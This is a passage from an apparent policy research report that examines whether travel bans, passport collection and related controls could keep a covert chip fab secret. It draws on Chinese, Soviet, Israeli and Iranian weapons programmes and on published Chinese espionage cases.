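After Mao's death in 1976, China began sending some of its weapons scientists abroad. A computing specialist at the Beijing institute of the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which runs the nuclear weapons programme, spent 1983 at Yale. In June 1988 Yu Min, the main designer of China's hydrogen bomb, visited Los Alamos with four colleagues from the academy. Yang Fujia, a physicist at Fudan University in Shanghai with close ties to the programme, arranged the trip. When Hecker visited in 1994, he learned that the academy's director could approve foreign visits himself unless they involved foreign officials.

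China also showed Americans its own sites. Agnew toured Lop Nur in the early 1980s and took rock samples home for Los Alamos to analyse. In 1990 Yang invited a group that included Danny Stillman, an intelligence specialist at Los Alamos. Physics Today's *The Chinese nuclear tests, 1964-1996* reports that Chinese officials knew exactly who Stillman was and suggests they wanted Washington to see what China could do, because nuclear weapons deter only an enemy who knows about them. By 1988 the American scholars John Lewis and Xue Litai had published a detailed history, *China Builds the Bomb*, and Hecker says Lewis developed connections inside the weapons programme while writing it.

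This openness did not last. Hecker helped run seminars on nuclear security with Chinese weapons specialists that at first alternated between Beijing and Stanford University. He writes that foreign travel became "severely restricted" for the Chinese participants after 2013, so the organisers held the seminars in China, though some senior colleagues still came to Stanford. Unlike most evidence on AI companies, this account comes from a named witness who dealt with the people concerned. But Hecker does not say who imposed the restrictions, whether anyone collected passports or how often officials refused a trip. Most participants worked on nuclear policy and risk, so people who design or build warheads may face stricter rules.

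Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI experts in private firms now required to secure approval* summarises Bloomberg's reporting on AI staff and lists nuclear scientists among those whose travel China was already limiting.

There appear to be no comparable reports about missile engineers. Those with access to state secrets are subject to the approval rules for cleared staff, and the case of the rocket-engine institute in Xi'an shows that employers in the field use cooling-off periods. It is not publicly known how often missile engineers get permission to go abroad.

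The weapons academy has about 23,000 staff, roughly 10,000 of them technical professionals. It runs a graduate school, which had 1,266 students at the end of 2021. Hecker writes that students enter "inside the security fence" and that leaders of the weapons programme supervise them. The school lets the academy train young scientists before they have built careers elsewhere and makes the academy less dependent on people returning from abroad. The national rules of 2016 require the school to hold the passports of students who have access to secrets.

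### How chip engineers differ

In the 1960s the state controlled nearly every job a Chinese physicist could hold. It assigned graduates to jobs, and an employee who quit Plant 221 would have had no private company to join. He would also have had trouble finding food and housing, because rations and residence permits depended on official registration. A chip engineer today can resign and look for work at another Chinese company, perhaps for higher pay. To keep him, a covert fab would have to offer better terms, enforce a cooling-off period or persuade other companies not to hire him.

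Chinese bomb designers also could not work for foreign employers such as Los Alamos, and direct links between China and the United States had been cut since 1950. Chip engineers, by contrast, have skills that ordinary companies in many countries want, and some of the most valuable have already worked for those companies. They may have former colleagues, savings or a home abroad.

Almost nobody in China could travel abroad for private reasons in the 1960s, so the nuclear programme did not need a special system to stop its staff from taking foreign holidays. The few trips abroad were official. Yang Fujia spent 1963 to 1965 on a fellowship at a physics institute in Copenhagen, where he befriended an American who later worked at Los Alamos. Qian Sanqiang, a leader of the bomb programme who had tried to recruit Yang in 1960, had nominated him. Chip engineers today routinely attend foreign conferences,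 meet foreign suppliers and take holidays abroad, so friends and business contacts may notice if they suddenly stop.

Communications have changed as much as travel. Letters were almost the only way a soldier at Lop Nur could reach his family, so censors could monitor most of that contact by reading his mail, but engineers now carry phones.

The nuclear programme also had to keep its central secret only until the first test. China then announced the bomb, and the government later gave the scientists medals and put the names of more than 30,000 workers on a memorial at Plant 221. Engineers at a covert fab, by contrast, might never be able to tell anyone about their work.

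## Soviet, Israeli and Iranian weapons staff

China's Plant 221 was a copy of a Soviet closed city, but the Soviet Union also barred people from emigrating for years after they left secret jobs, a control that China hardly needed in the 1960s. Russia kept a version of that rule. Two men who had worked with rockets challenged it at the European Court of Human Rights, which had to decide whether a travel ban protects secrets at all. Israel and Iran let some of their nuclear staff go abroad, with results that neither government wanted.

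### Closed cities and refused exits

The Soviet nuclear ministry ran ten closed cities. Official maps omitted them, and each took the name of a larger town plus a number, so Sarov, which housed a weapons laboratory, became Arzamas-16. Residents lived behind guarded fences and needed passes to enter or leave. In the early years many could not leave even for a holiday, though they had better housing and better-stocked shops than most Soviet citizens.

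Many people with access to secrets lived in ordinary towns, where the Soviet authorities relied on clearances. Officials graded secrets as especially important, top secret or secret, and staff signed undertakings in return for access. The European Court of Human Rights' *Bartik v. Russia* (2006) reproduces one that Arkadiy Bartik, who worked on rockets, signed in May 1989. He agreed not to visit foreign embassies or contact foreigners, directly or through someone else, without the consent of his employer or the authorities. He also acknowledged that he could travel abroad only as the rules allowed.

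Soviet travel restrictions continued after an employee left the job, and officials often gave no end date. Vladimir Slepak, a radio engineer in Moscow, applied to emigrate in 1970. The authorities refused, saying he knew secrets from a job he had already left, and he could not leave until 1987.

A shorter waiting period failed to protect one of the Soviet Union's best designs, a gas centrifuge that enriches uranium by spinning it at very high speed. Captured German and Austrian specialists helped develop it after the Second World War. One of them, the Austrian Gernot Zippe, spent about two years away from secret work before the authorities let him go home in 1956, without his notes. By 1960 he had rebuilt the machine from memory at the University of Virginia. Western enrichment plants later used designs descended from it.

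In May 1991 the Soviet Union put its exit restrictions into a statute. Officials could refuse a passport to anyone who knew state secrets, but employers had to warn recruits about this and have them sign a contract first. Russia's replacement law of August 1996 added a time limit. People with access to the two higher grades of secret could be barred from leaving for up to five years after their last access, and a government commission could extend the ban to ten.

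### Bartik and Soltysyak

Bartik joined Raduga, a state corporation that developed rocket and space devices, in 1977 and resigned on 20 August 1996, just after the new law took effect. Early the next year his father fell ill in Germany, and Bartik applied for the passport that Russians need for foreign travel. The passport office refused the application on his former employer's recommendation, and the commission upheld the refusal without giving reasons.

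Bartik then went to the Moscow City Court, which considered whether the top-secret material in his old workbooks was still sensitive. Letters to some of the organisations that had produced it went unanswered. The court accepted the word of the Raduga executive in charge of security and left the ban in place until 14 August 2001. The government had counted five years from the day Bartik handed back a briefcase, a seal and his notebooks, although he said he had seen almost nothing secret since 1989. He got his passport in October 2001, after 24 years without going abroad, and moved to the United States.

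Sergey Soltysyak was an officer at Baikonur, the launch site in Kazakhstan that Russia rents. From 1986 he had access to top-secret information about rocket tests, including launch parameters and results. When he retired in 2004, officials destroyed his service travel document, and the next year they told him he could not have a private one until August 2009. The European Court of Human Rights' *Soltysyak v. Russia* (2011) records that his father and brother lived in Kyiv, his mother was buried in Ukraine, and he had an aunt and uncle in Latvia. The government said he last saw secret information in December 2003, so the five-year restriction ended in December 2008, and the court found no legal basis for restricting his travel after that.

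In Bartik's case, Russia cited little more than national security and the ban being temporary. It argued harder against Soltysyak, saying that the state could not easily protect its citizens abroad and that military research might reach foreign intelligence services or terrorists. It added that he was a soldier who had signed a contract accepting the possible ban in return for a 20 per cent pay rise. Soltysyak replied that the rise was poor compensation for five years without visits to his closest relatives.

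Both men won their cases. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that national security was a legitimate reason to restrict travel, but it could not see how these bans served it. The court described the Soviet travel ban as part of a system in which the state also controlled incoming and outgoing letters and stopped citizens from meeting foreigners unsupervised inside the country. Once Russia had given up those other controls, someone who wanted to reveal a secret no longer had to travel to do it.

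In Soltysyak's case the European Court of Human Rights added that he could pass on what he knew without going abroad or meeting anyone. The judges dismissed the risk of abduction as conjecture, because Russia applied the same ban to everyone with past access and had never assessed the risk to him individually. He had agreed to the ban in writing and received a pay rise, but the judges found that his consent did not make the ban any more effective at protecting the secret. The court awarded each man 3,000 euros for distress.

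### Can a secret leave without the person?

Adolf Tolkachev, an engineer at a Moscow radar design bureau, gave the CIA thousands of pages about Soviet aircraft radars and weapons between 1979 and 1985. He handed over all of it in Moscow, even though the state censored letters and watched foreigners closely. The authorities caught him in 1985 and executed him the following year.

But Tolkachev's case also supports the best reply to the judges. The CIA ignored his first approaches for more than a year because its officers feared a trap, and it later met him about 20 times in person. A message contains only what the sender thinks to include, and the recipient may not believe it. In a debriefing, specialists can ask follow-up questions, show photographs to the source and test whether the account is consistent. A debriefing abroad can last weeks, and the source does not have to go home past the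 secret police each evening. A phone call or an uploaded file may leave a record that investigators find months later.

A travel ban also affects whether someone wants to talk. An engineer who can emigrate can tell everything and be out of reach of prosecution, while one who has to stay would risk prison or worse. The judgments record no such argument from Russia, which focused on the risk to travellers who did not want to talk and said little about those who did, so the judges never had to answer it. They also did not decide that travel bans are always useless. They were ruling on a law that barred everyone with past access from any private trip, however short, and left no room to consider whether a milder restriction would be enough.

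The reply matters more for some secrets than for others. A process engineer could not put years of experience with etching or lithography into a text message, and a foreign company would want to work with her in person. The judges' argument is much stronger for a covert fab's location and purpose, which would fit in a short message and could be checked with satellite images or inspections.

The argument against travel bans is weaker in a country that still monitors its citizens' communications. Russia had largely stopped doing so in the 1990s, but China monitors much of its phone and internet traffic, so a travel ban there can still block a route that this monitoring would miss. The monitoring itself now misses more, though, because encrypted messages are far harder to intercept than letters.

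Russia's system had an obvious gap. While the ban was in force, Soltysyak could still enter Ukraine with his internal identity document, so a foreign intelligence officer could have met him in Kyiv.

Russia had promised to end the restriction when it joined the Council of Europe in 1996, but by 2011 it was the only member that still stopped former holders of secrets from making private trips abroad. In *Berkovich and Others v. Russia* (2018), the European Court of Human Rights ruled against the ban again and asked the Council's Committee of Ministers to work out what Russia had to change. Russia left the Council in 2022. Reuters reported in December 2023 that people under travel bans, including those with access to state secrets, now had to hand in their passports within five days.

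### How Mordechai Vanunu left Israel

Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a technician at the Dimona nuclear centre in the Negev desert, gave a British newspaper photographs of the plant where Israel made material for nuclear weapons.

Dimona's staff could travel abroad, but there were rules about where and how. When Vanunu joined, he promised not to visit Arab or Communist countries for five years after leaving. He later disobeyed his employer's instructions on a trip to North America. Hall (2026) writes in *40 years later*, an article for the anti-nuclear group IPPNW, that the security office questioned Vanunu three times in 1984, once after a trip to France. By then Vanunu was openly campaigning for the rights of Arab Israelis.

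He lost his job early in 1985 and got it back with his union's help. According to *Punishment Worse Than the Crime*, a 2004 opinion article in the Los Angeles Times, he then smuggled in a camera and shot two rolls of film during dull night shifts in the control room. The article says his employer dismissed him in the summer of 1985 as a troublemaker and possible security risk, but Hall says he resigned on 27 October.

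On 19 January 1986 he sailed from Israel with the undeveloped film. His former girlfriend, Judy Zimmet, who went with him to the ship, told the Los Angeles Times (*Missing Israeli Nuclear Aide Called Pro-Arab*) that he wanted a quiet new life. He seems to have had a valid passport and no exit ban, and his employer apparently did not know about the photographs. Although he had promised to stay out of Communist countries, he changed planes in Moscow on the way to Thailand and stayed the night. In Nepal he went to the Soviet embassy to ask about visiting the Soviet Union.

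China's rules for cleared staff would probably have stopped Mordechai Vanunu at the port. Even the six-month cooling-off period that Xie gives for the lowest grade would have kept him in the country until late April, and a man who worked with plutonium would surely have had a higher grade. But he could have left once the restriction ended, and his photographs would still have been useful.

#### What one technician revealed

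Vanunu ended up in Australia, where Peter Hounam of The Sunday Times flew to meet him. In *Mordechai Vanunu*, Hounam describes him as a first-hand witness to the work of a secret underground plutonium plant that made nuclear weapon cores and chemicals for fusion bombs.

The newspaper took him to London, sent a reporter to Israel to check who he was, and had two nuclear weapons experts, Frank Barnaby and Theodore Taylor, examine his account. The checks took weeks. About 60 photographs from inside the plant were not enough on their own to persuade the newspaper, which is good evidence that having the source present in person is valuable.

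A technician on shift can see how much a plant produces. Vanunu said the plant produced about 30 kilograms of plutonium a year and that each weapon took about 4 kilograms. That is enough for seven or eight weapons a year, or 150 over 20 years. Published estimates based on his information ranged from about 100 to 200 weapons. A technician at a covert fab who knew how many wafers left the line each week could help a foreign government make a similar estimate.

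He had worked on materials, not on assembling weapons, so he had no direct evidence that Israel was making two-stage hydrogen bombs, although some reports said it was. Foreign governments already believed that Israel had the bomb, but they had lacked a witness whose evidence the public could see.

Israel found out before the newspaper went to press. A Mossad agent posing as an American tourist persuaded Vanunu to fly with her to Rome, where her colleagues drugged him on 30 September and took him to Israel by ship. The Sunday Times still published on 5 October. Israel at first refused to confirm that it was holding him. Vanunu wrote the place and time of his capture and his flight number on his hand, and waiting reporters read them when he held it against the window of the van taking him to court.

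#### The travel ban since 2004

Vanunu served his full 18-year sentence for treason and espionage. When he left prison in April 2004, officials considered holding him without trial, but the attorney general rejected that as illegal, according to Amnesty International (2010). Officials instead restricted him under a military order, which they have kept renewing. He may not leave Israel or speak to foreigners without permission. He must keep 500 metres away from airports and border crossings and 90 metres from embassies, and the authorities monitor his phone and internet use.

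Israel has in effect applied the old Soviet combination of controls to one man, Mordechai Vanunu, but he has kept talking. He gave interviews to foreign journalists soon after his release, and in 2010 he went back to prison for three months over his contacts with foreigners.

The official reason for the ban is that Vanunu knows more than he has told. Yehiel Horev, then the defence ministry's security chief, said in 2004 that Vanunu still remembered sensitive secrets. A year later the interior minister refused him a passport on similar grounds, according to The Irish Times' *Israel to ban Vanunu for further 12 months*. Scoop's *Israeli court says nuclear hero must remain* reports a ruling that he was still a source of classified information in 2013. In December 2019 the Supreme Court found it close to certain that he would publish what he knew if it lifted the restrictions.

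Vanunu answers that Barnaby put all his secrets into a book in 1989. The American weapons scientist Ray Kidder also offered to challenge any official claim that Vanunu knew technical information not already public. The 2013 ruling relied partly on secret evidence, so outsiders cannot settle whether he did, but a technician's knowledge of a plant he left in 1985 must have lost most of its technical value. The 2004 Los Angeles Times article suggests a more plausible worry, that he would campaign abroad against Israel's policy of silence and embarrass its government.

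The ban appears to remain in force. Ynetnews' *Israeli nuclear whistleblower gets offer to live with wife in Oslo* reports that Norway agreed to let him live there with his Norwegian wife, but Israel has not let him go. In July 2024 he posted online that the authorities had renewed all the restrictions for another year. Hall wrote in September 2026 that he still could not leave, but the latest renewal she gives a date for is the one in his post, and his online account no longer exists.

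### Shahram Amiri's pilgrimage

In mid-2009 Iran let Shahram Amiri go on a pilgrimage to Saudi Arabia while his wife and young son stayed at home. He was a researcher at Malek-Ashtar University of Technology in Tehran, which has ties to the defence ministry. He disappeared in Medina, and Iran accused the United States and Saudi Arabia of kidnapping him. In March 2010 ABC News reported that he had defected and was helping the CIA.

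Amiri's accounts contradicted each other. In June 2010 Iranian state television broadcast a video in which he said American and Saudi agents had kidnapped him and taken him to the United States. In another video, posted online at about the same time, he said he was there freely and wanted to continue his studies. In a third he claimed to have escaped from American agents. In July he walked into the office in Washington that represents Iran's interests and asked to go home. Officials in Tehran welcomed him as a hero. He told reporters that he was a simple researcher with no secret information and that the Americans had offered him $50 million to stay.

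American officials, most of them unnamed, said he had come willingly. They told The New York Times that he had been an informant inside Iran for several years. The Washington Post reported that the CIA had promised him about $5 million, most of which he left behind. Hillary Clinton, then secretary of state, said publicly that he had been in the country of his own free will and was free to go.

Emails that the State Department released in 2015 seem to concern him but do not name him. Days before he surfaced in Washington, an American diplomat wrote in one of them that "our friend" needed a way out. The email suggests the Americans were prepared to let him leave, but it does not show how he had arrived.

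Tehran welcomed him at first, but the authorities later arrested him, and his family believed he had received a ten-year prison sentence. In August 2016 his mother told the BBC that his body had been returned with rope marks around the neck. A judiciary spokesman then confirmed that Iran had executed him for giving vital information to the United States. This is difficult to reconcile with Iran's earlier claim that foreign agents had kidnapped an innocent researcher. The American account fits the known facts better, but it comes from officials who had their own reasons to deny a kidnapping, and Iran published no evidence from the trial.

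Amiri's family is the most likely reason he returned to Iran, where he risked execution. American officials told reporters that he had worried about them and that Iran might have put pressure on him through them. Nobody has published proof of a threat, and he might have returned without one because he had not seen his child for a year.

But he returned too late for Iran to keep what he knew secret. If The New York Times' sources were right, he had been giving information to the CIA for years before the pilgrimage, and he then spent about a year in the United States. Having a wife and son in Iran did not prevent any of this. His return did give Iran the chance to make an example of him, which may have discouraged other scientists from doing the same.

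### Whom to cover, and for how long

Vanunu's case is the strongest argument for covering junior staff, because restrictions on designers and managers would not have applied to a man who worked shifts in a control room. The managers of a covert fab would have to restrict anyone who could tell what the plant made or how much, and they would need to watch people who were about to lose their jobs as carefully as those who had already left. Amiri's case shows the limits of requiring permission to travel, because Iran allowed his trip. It was a pilgrimage, which a sensible official might approve.

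The right length for a travel ban depends on how quickly the secret goes out of date. Five years might be enough for test results from a rocket that the army has since replaced, but two years was too short for Zippe's centrifuge. The existence of a covert fab would have to stay secret for as long as the treaty lasted. Israel has restricted Vanunu for 22 years since his release. A government hiding a fab might have to restrict hundreds or thousands of people for that long, most of whom had done nothing wrong, and the number would rise every time someone retired.

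Officials who approve trips look to a traveller's relatives for some assurance that the traveller will come back. China's reported approval rule for some executives' families appears to serve that purpose. Relatives abroad worry officials for the same reason. When Bartik signed a new undertaking in 1994, he had to report any contact with relatives who lived abroad or planned to move there. His father, who was in Germany, gave him a reason to apply for a passport.

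Keeping relatives at home would have done little to deter Vanunu, who had no wife or children in Israel when he left and whose father said the two had been estranged for years. It also offers no protection against someone like Tolkachev, who stayed in Moscow with his family and met the CIA there.

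## Where Chinese staff convicted of spying were recruited

Restrictions on foreign travel protect secrets best if foreign intelligence services recruit Chinese staff outside China. Chinese authorities and state media have published enough spy cases for a rough test. Many come from the Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's main civilian intelligence and counter-intelligence service. The table sorts 13 published cases of people who had inside information about government, defence or industry. It is not a complete list.

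| Where contact began | People | Cases with a reported punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Abroad | Two government officials, a future official, two defence employees, a postdoctoral researcher, a married couple in government jobs | 2 of 7 |
| Online or otherwise from a distance | A cryptography technician, a former research-institute engineer | 2 of 2 |
| Apparently inside China | A rare-earth manager | 1 of 1 |
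| Not clear | A former state employee, a former chip engineer, a defence researcher | 3 of 3 |

Cases involving contact abroad form the largest group, but that group includes every case without a reported punishment. In the eight cases with a reported punishment, only two people had clearly met their recruiters abroad.

### Contact on approved trips

Four of the seven people or couples in the first row met their recruiters while working or studying abroad for the state. Zeng's employer, a military-industrial group where he handled secrets, sent him to study in Italy. According to Global Times' *China's state security authority cracks CIA espionage case* (2023), a US embassy official called Seth befriended him there over dinners, outings and operas. Seth then revealed that he worked for the CIA, offered a large payment and promised to help Zeng's family move to the United States. Zeng allegedly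 signed an agreement, received training and kept meeting CIA officers after returning to China, giving them "core information". The MSS did not say how long this lasted. It announced in August 2023 that it had sent the case to prosecutors, and no sentence appears to have been published.

A defence researcher surnamed Hou was also recruited on an official trip. The fullest account comes from the state television programme *Lost Abroad* (2023), which the Institute of Metal Research, a state institute, summarised online. Hou's employer sent him to an American university in January 2013, although he was classed as important cleared staff. A professor introduced him to "Jacob", supposedly a consultant, who paid him $600 to $700 for short reports based on public information. That July, while Hou's wife and child were visiting, Jacob began asking direct questions about Chinese technology. Hou realised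 he was probably dealing with an intelligence officer but complied, partly because he feared for his family. If the account is accurate, it suggests another reason for controlling relatives' trips, since a foreign service can use a family abroad to pressure a recruit.

Hou returned to the United States for a conference in 2016 and slipped away from his colleagues on two nights to meet American officers. One officer asked prepared questions, and a technical specialist asked follow-ups. Investigators later counted 11 secret items, two of them top secret, among the material he had passed on. According to the programme, the hotel meetings took place on an official trip because foreign services consider meeting recruits inside China more dangerous. But state security officers had questioned Hou in 2014, and he was still able to attend the conference. They did not detain him until July 2021. Radio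 Free Asia's *All eyes on spies as US and China trade espionage accusations* reports that he went on trial in Chengdu; no verdict appears to be public.

The most recent case, published on 23 November 2026, concerns an official surnamed Ma. A foreign officer called "Kailin" met him during an overseas posting on the pretext of learning Chinese. Ma leaked sensitive information, including an internal telephone directory, according to The Straits Times' *China sentences official to death for spying for foreign power* (2026). A second officer then threatened to report him to the Chinese authorities unless he cooperated. China's severe penalties may deter people from leaking in the first place, but they also gave the second officer leverage over Ma once he had done so.

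Ma kept spying after he went home. He sent more than 100 reports, including 35 items that officials later judged to be state secrets, and received over a million yuan (about $150,000), according to The Straits Times' *Chinese official sentenced to death for leaking secrets to foreign country* (2026). A court sentenced him to death. The announcement called the operation "long-running" but gave no dates.

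Another ministry official met a foreign diplomat on a posting abroad, spied for several years and kept 5,200 documents, 59 of them top secret. A court gave him a suspended death sentence in February 2019, according to *China* (2025), a report by Nessuno tocchi Caino, an Italian group that campaigns against the death penalty.

Requiring travel approval would not have prevented any of these four first meetings unless the state had also given up the posting or study visit.

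Hao's case shows a different gap, because he met his recruiters before he had his government job. He was studying in Japan and applying for an American visa when an embassy officer called Ted treated him to dinner, gave him presents and paid him to help write papers, according to Global Times' *China's state security authority cracks CIA espionage case involving Chinese state official* (2023). Ted introduced a colleague, who recruited Hao for the CIA and told him to find work in an important part of a ministry. Hao did so and allegedly passed on sensitive government information. His later meetings with the CIA took place inside China, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *China government employee accused of spying for US* (2023). The MSS was still investigating when it announced the case and did not say how long he had spied.

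A postdoctoral researcher surnamed Zhang was also approached abroad, before he joined a defence institute. He had already worked on a classified project during his doctorate. A supposed investment consultant paid him for advice, at first on academic topics and gradually on his earlier research. After Zhang returned to China and started his new job, counter-espionage training there made him suspicious. He stopped cooperating and described the contacts in a routine conversation at work, so his employer learned of them without needing to hold his passport. Global Times' *Defense industry employee spared from prosecution after voluntarily reporting foreign spy recruitment* (2026) says that the authorities did not prosecute him, partly because the leak had caused no serious harm.

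Phoebe Zhang reports in *Beijing's top anti-spy agency accuses Chinese married couple* that the couple allegedly began working for MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, while in the United Kingdom.

### Staff who offered secrets themselves

Huang Yu was a computer technician at an institute in Sichuan that helped develop ciphers for the government and the armed forces. He contacted a foreign intelligence service through its website and included classified military codes, according to the South China Morning Post's *China reveals it executed scientist for spying in 2016*. The service recruited him after confirming that the codes were genuine.

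The accounts disagree about when he made the offer. Ma Chi's *Man sentenced to death for leaking State secrets* (2016) says he learned in 2002 that he would lose his job and met a foreign officer that June in a hotel in Southeast Asia, while still employed. Shine's *Death sentence over selling of state secrets* says he made the offer after his dismissal in 2004, yet it dates the leaks from 2002.

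Huang then travelled often, telling people that he was going abroad for meetings. He made contact with the officer 21 times, including at meetings in Southeast Asia and Hong Kong. He handed over more than 150,000 documents, 90 of them top secret, and earned about $700,000. When he ran short of material, he asked his wife to copy files at her institute and took others from his brother-in-law's computer while repairing it. Both relatives went to prison for negligence, and 29 former colleagues were punished. The authorities arrested Huang in 2011 and executed him in May 2016.

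A travel ban could not have prevented Huang's first message, but it would have made his next nine years of spying much harder. Shine reports that his frequent trips and sudden wealth eventually gave him away, so a ban would also have removed one of those clues.

Liu, a former assistant engineer at a research institute, also made the first approach. He believed his employer had unfairly denied him promotion, and he copied secret files before he resigned. He then joined an investment firm, lost money on shares and ran up debts. Global Times' *Researcher sentenced to death for selling state secrets after resignation* (2025) reports that he offered the files to a foreign service, which bought some very cheaply and then cut off contact. Within months he was travelling through several countries trying to sell secrets again. Chinese officers had been monitoring his communications with foreign services.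 The MSS announced his death sentence in March 2025 without saying where he worked, which secrets he sold or exactly how long he had been selling them.

A cooling-off period might have kept Liu in China during that second attempt, depending on his grade and when he resigned. It would also have been relevant to a man surnamed Zhang, who had been core cleared staff at a state agency. Reuters' *China's state secrets leak prompts rare death sentence for ex-employee* (2024) reports that foreign services targeted him after he left the agency, and that he went abroad to meet an officer, who made him sign an agreement and took his USB drive. Somebody seems to have contacted him before the trip, since Voice of Nigeria's *China Hands Death Sentence To State Secrets Leaker* says he was "reportedly lured overseas".

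According to Lee Hyun-woo's *Researcher Who Leaked Chinese Military Secrets Abroad Arrested*, border officers caught Zhang Jiange, a senior defence researcher, at an airport with confidential research in his bag, and a court sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

### Contact without a foreign trip

Two cases the MSS published in April 2026 are closer to the chip industry. In one, a foreign metals company used a Chinese employee to bribe Cheng, the deputy general manager of a Chinese rare-earth company. Cheng supplied seven secret items, including the size of China's reserves and its prices. In the other, an engineer who had left a chip company gave its core production processes to a "foreign organization". Global Times' *Chinese state security authorities warn of industrial chain risks* (2026) says both men were punished but doesn't specify the punishments, how long the leaks lasted, or how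 the engineer's contact with the organization began. The organization could have been a competing chipmaker, since the MSS called the processes trade secrets.

Cheng did not need to meet a foreigner or leave the country. Someone trying to bribe a chip engineer could likewise use a supplier's local salesman, and travel approval records would not show the meeting.

Foreign services also reach people in China online. Global Times' *China's MSS exposes foreign espionage cases involving online romance, job offers* (2026) summarises three such approaches that the MSS described in November 2026. One man photographed a military site for a woman he thought was his girlfriend, and another took pictures near the border for 500 yuan an assignment. The third, a taxi driver, went to collect a laptop from a secret facility at an online acquaintance's request. Guards stopped him, and he reported the acquaintance.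 The table leaves out all three because none is described as having access to secrets through his job, though people without such access can still photograph the outside of a building.

### Why the published cases are a skewed sample

Chinese courts rarely publish state security cases, as AP's *China sentences an official to death for spying and leaking national secrets* (2026) notes, so outsiders usually cannot check the official version. Reuters could not verify the report on Ma, which did not name his employer or the country he spied for.

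The authorities also choose when to publicize cases. The MSS revealed the ministry official's 2019 sentence more than six years later. It announced the Zeng and Hao cases ten days apart in August 2023, soon after a broader Counter-Espionage Law took effect, and Global Times (2023) quoted experts who presented them as a warning to people studying and working abroad. An analyst quoted in South China Morning Post's *China spy agency widens remit as well as reach* calls the ministry's social media account mainly a propaganda channel. Guo Min, a former deputy head of a police station, dismisses the publicity as "not real counter-espionage" in Radio Free Asia's *How not to get seduced by foreign spies* (2025).

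An agency that wants to warn travellers will tend to pick stories about travellers, which probably inflates the first row of the table. It may also avoid publicising recruitments inside China, because they would embarrass the people responsible for preventing them.

The cases include only spies who were caught. They may undercount people who volunteered from home and never travelled, since trips helped expose Huang. They also omit anyone who left the country and talked abroad, as Vanunu did, unless China got that person back. If the stories are broadly true, the cases show that contact can begin in several ways, but they cannot show what share of contacts begins abroad.

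### The CIA's public appeals

The CIA now openly invites people in China to do what Huang did. In October 2024 it published Mandarin instructions for contacting it securely online, and it released recruitment videos in 2025 and 2026. In a February 2026 video that appeared to target disaffected military officers, it asked for information about China's leaders and armed forces, according to AFP's *Beijing vows 'measures' after CIA Chinese-language recruitment ad* (2026). China's foreign ministry promised "all necessary measures" against foreign espionage.

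AP reports that by November 2026 the five most-viewed videos on the CIA's YouTube channel were recruitment advertisements in Mandarin. The view counts are weak evidence that the advertisements worked. China blocks YouTube, so many viewers were probably outside the country, and the CIA has not published how many people got in touch or had anything useful to offer. The advertisements show that the agency thinks it worthwhile to seek sources who have never met one of its officers.

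### The CIA's losses between 2010 and 2012

Making contact from inside China is possible but can be extremely dangerous. The New York Times reported in May 2017 that China had killed at least a dozen CIA sources between the last weeks of 2010 and the end of 2012, and that the agency lost 18 to 20 in all, including those imprisoned. It cited current and former American officials, three of whom said one man was shot in front of colleagues in the courtyard of a government building. Foreign Policy reported in 2018 that China had executed about 30 sources.

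American investigators disagreed about whether the cause was a traitor inside the CIA or a Chinese breach of the system the agency used to communicate with its sources. Suspicion fell on Jerry Chun Shing Lee, a former CIA officer who pleaded guilty in 2019 to conspiring to give China defence information and was sentenced to 19 years in prison. Prosecutors did not publicly hold him responsible for the deaths.

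On either explanation, China found the sources by penetrating the CIA's own operations, and travel controls had little to do with it. The losses are strong evidence of what Chinese counter-intelligence can achieve with such access, but weaker evidence that it can spot a disloyal employee without it, since the CIA had managed to recruit all of these sources.

Huang was arrested in the same period, in 2011. According to Liz Lee of Reuters, state television showed an American flag and the Capitol when it covered his case in 2024, hinting that he had sold secrets to the United States, but no public evidence connects him to the CIA's losses. By China's account, he had been selling secrets for about nine years before the authorities caught him.

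## Whether the controls could seal a secret chip plant

Travel controls at a secret chip plant would make it hard for an engineer to emigrate or spend a week answering foreign specialists' questions, but they would do little to stop a short message sent from home, like the one that began Huang Yu's spying. Whether the plant stayed secret would also depend on how many people knew about it, how long it had to stay hidden and whether anyone believed the first person to reveal it.

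### How word could get out

People other than engineers could also expose a hidden site. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) lists contractors and local residents as possible informants. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) adds the technicians who maintain a data centre's air conditioning and the companies that sell it hardware. A chip plant depends on the same kinds of workers and suppliers.

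| Way out | Controls that could help | Evidence from earlier cases |
|---|---|---|
| Meetings on trips abroad | Travel approval, passport collection | Zeng, Hou and Ma met foreign officers on study visits or postings that the state had arranged |
| Emigration or flight | Exit bans, passport collection, travel approval for relatives | Vanunu sailed from Israel with his film; Amiri disappeared on a permitted pilgrimage |
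| Approaches inside China or online | Phone restrictions, monitoring, isolated teams, security training | Huang wrote to a foreign service through its website; a foreign company used a local employee to bribe the rare-earth manager Cheng |
| Relatives | Travel approval for relatives, orders to keep the work secret at home | Huang got files through his wife and brother-in-law; Hou complied partly because he feared for his family |
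| Foreign staff and suppliers | Hiring only Chinese nationals, avoiding foreign suppliers | Soviet advisers helped choose the site of Plant 221; a former ASML engineer recognised old colleagues in Shenzhen |
| Former employees | Cooling-off period, exit bans | Liu tried to sell files after resigning; Zippe went home and rebuilt a Soviet centrifuge from memory |

Travel controls would work best against emigration and meetings abroad. Unlike the employers of Zeng, Hou and Ma, a secret chip plant would have little reason to send its staff to foreign universities or embassies, so its managers could refuse almost every trip.

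Inside China, managers would have to rely on phone restrictions, surveillance, isolated teams and the fear of punishment, but similar measures did not stop Tolkachev from spying in Moscow.

Relatives are harder to control by law. Song and Guan explain that Order No. 841 does not automatically restrict a spouse's or child's own application for residence or nationality abroad. An engineer's daughter who applied independently to live in Canada would normally fall under the ordinary rules. To keep her in China, officials would probably have to use the approval requirement that Bloomberg reported for some executives' families, and the legal basis for that requirement is uncertain.

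#### Foreigners and people with two passports

Exit bans under Order No. 841 apply only to Chinese citizens. In Sinocism's translation, Article 5 provides for entry bans on foreigners, typically lasting one to five years. An entry ban does not stop a foreign technician from disclosing secrets he already knows.

Officials could use an older law, the Exit and Entry Administration Law, to detain a foreign technician at the border. Article 28 lets them stop foreigners from leaving if they are criminal suspects or defendants, or if another law or regulation forbids them to leave. CISTEC suggests that officials might use it against a foreigner who had broken export-control rules. But they would need a legal ground, and the technician's government would probably want to know what he had been working on.

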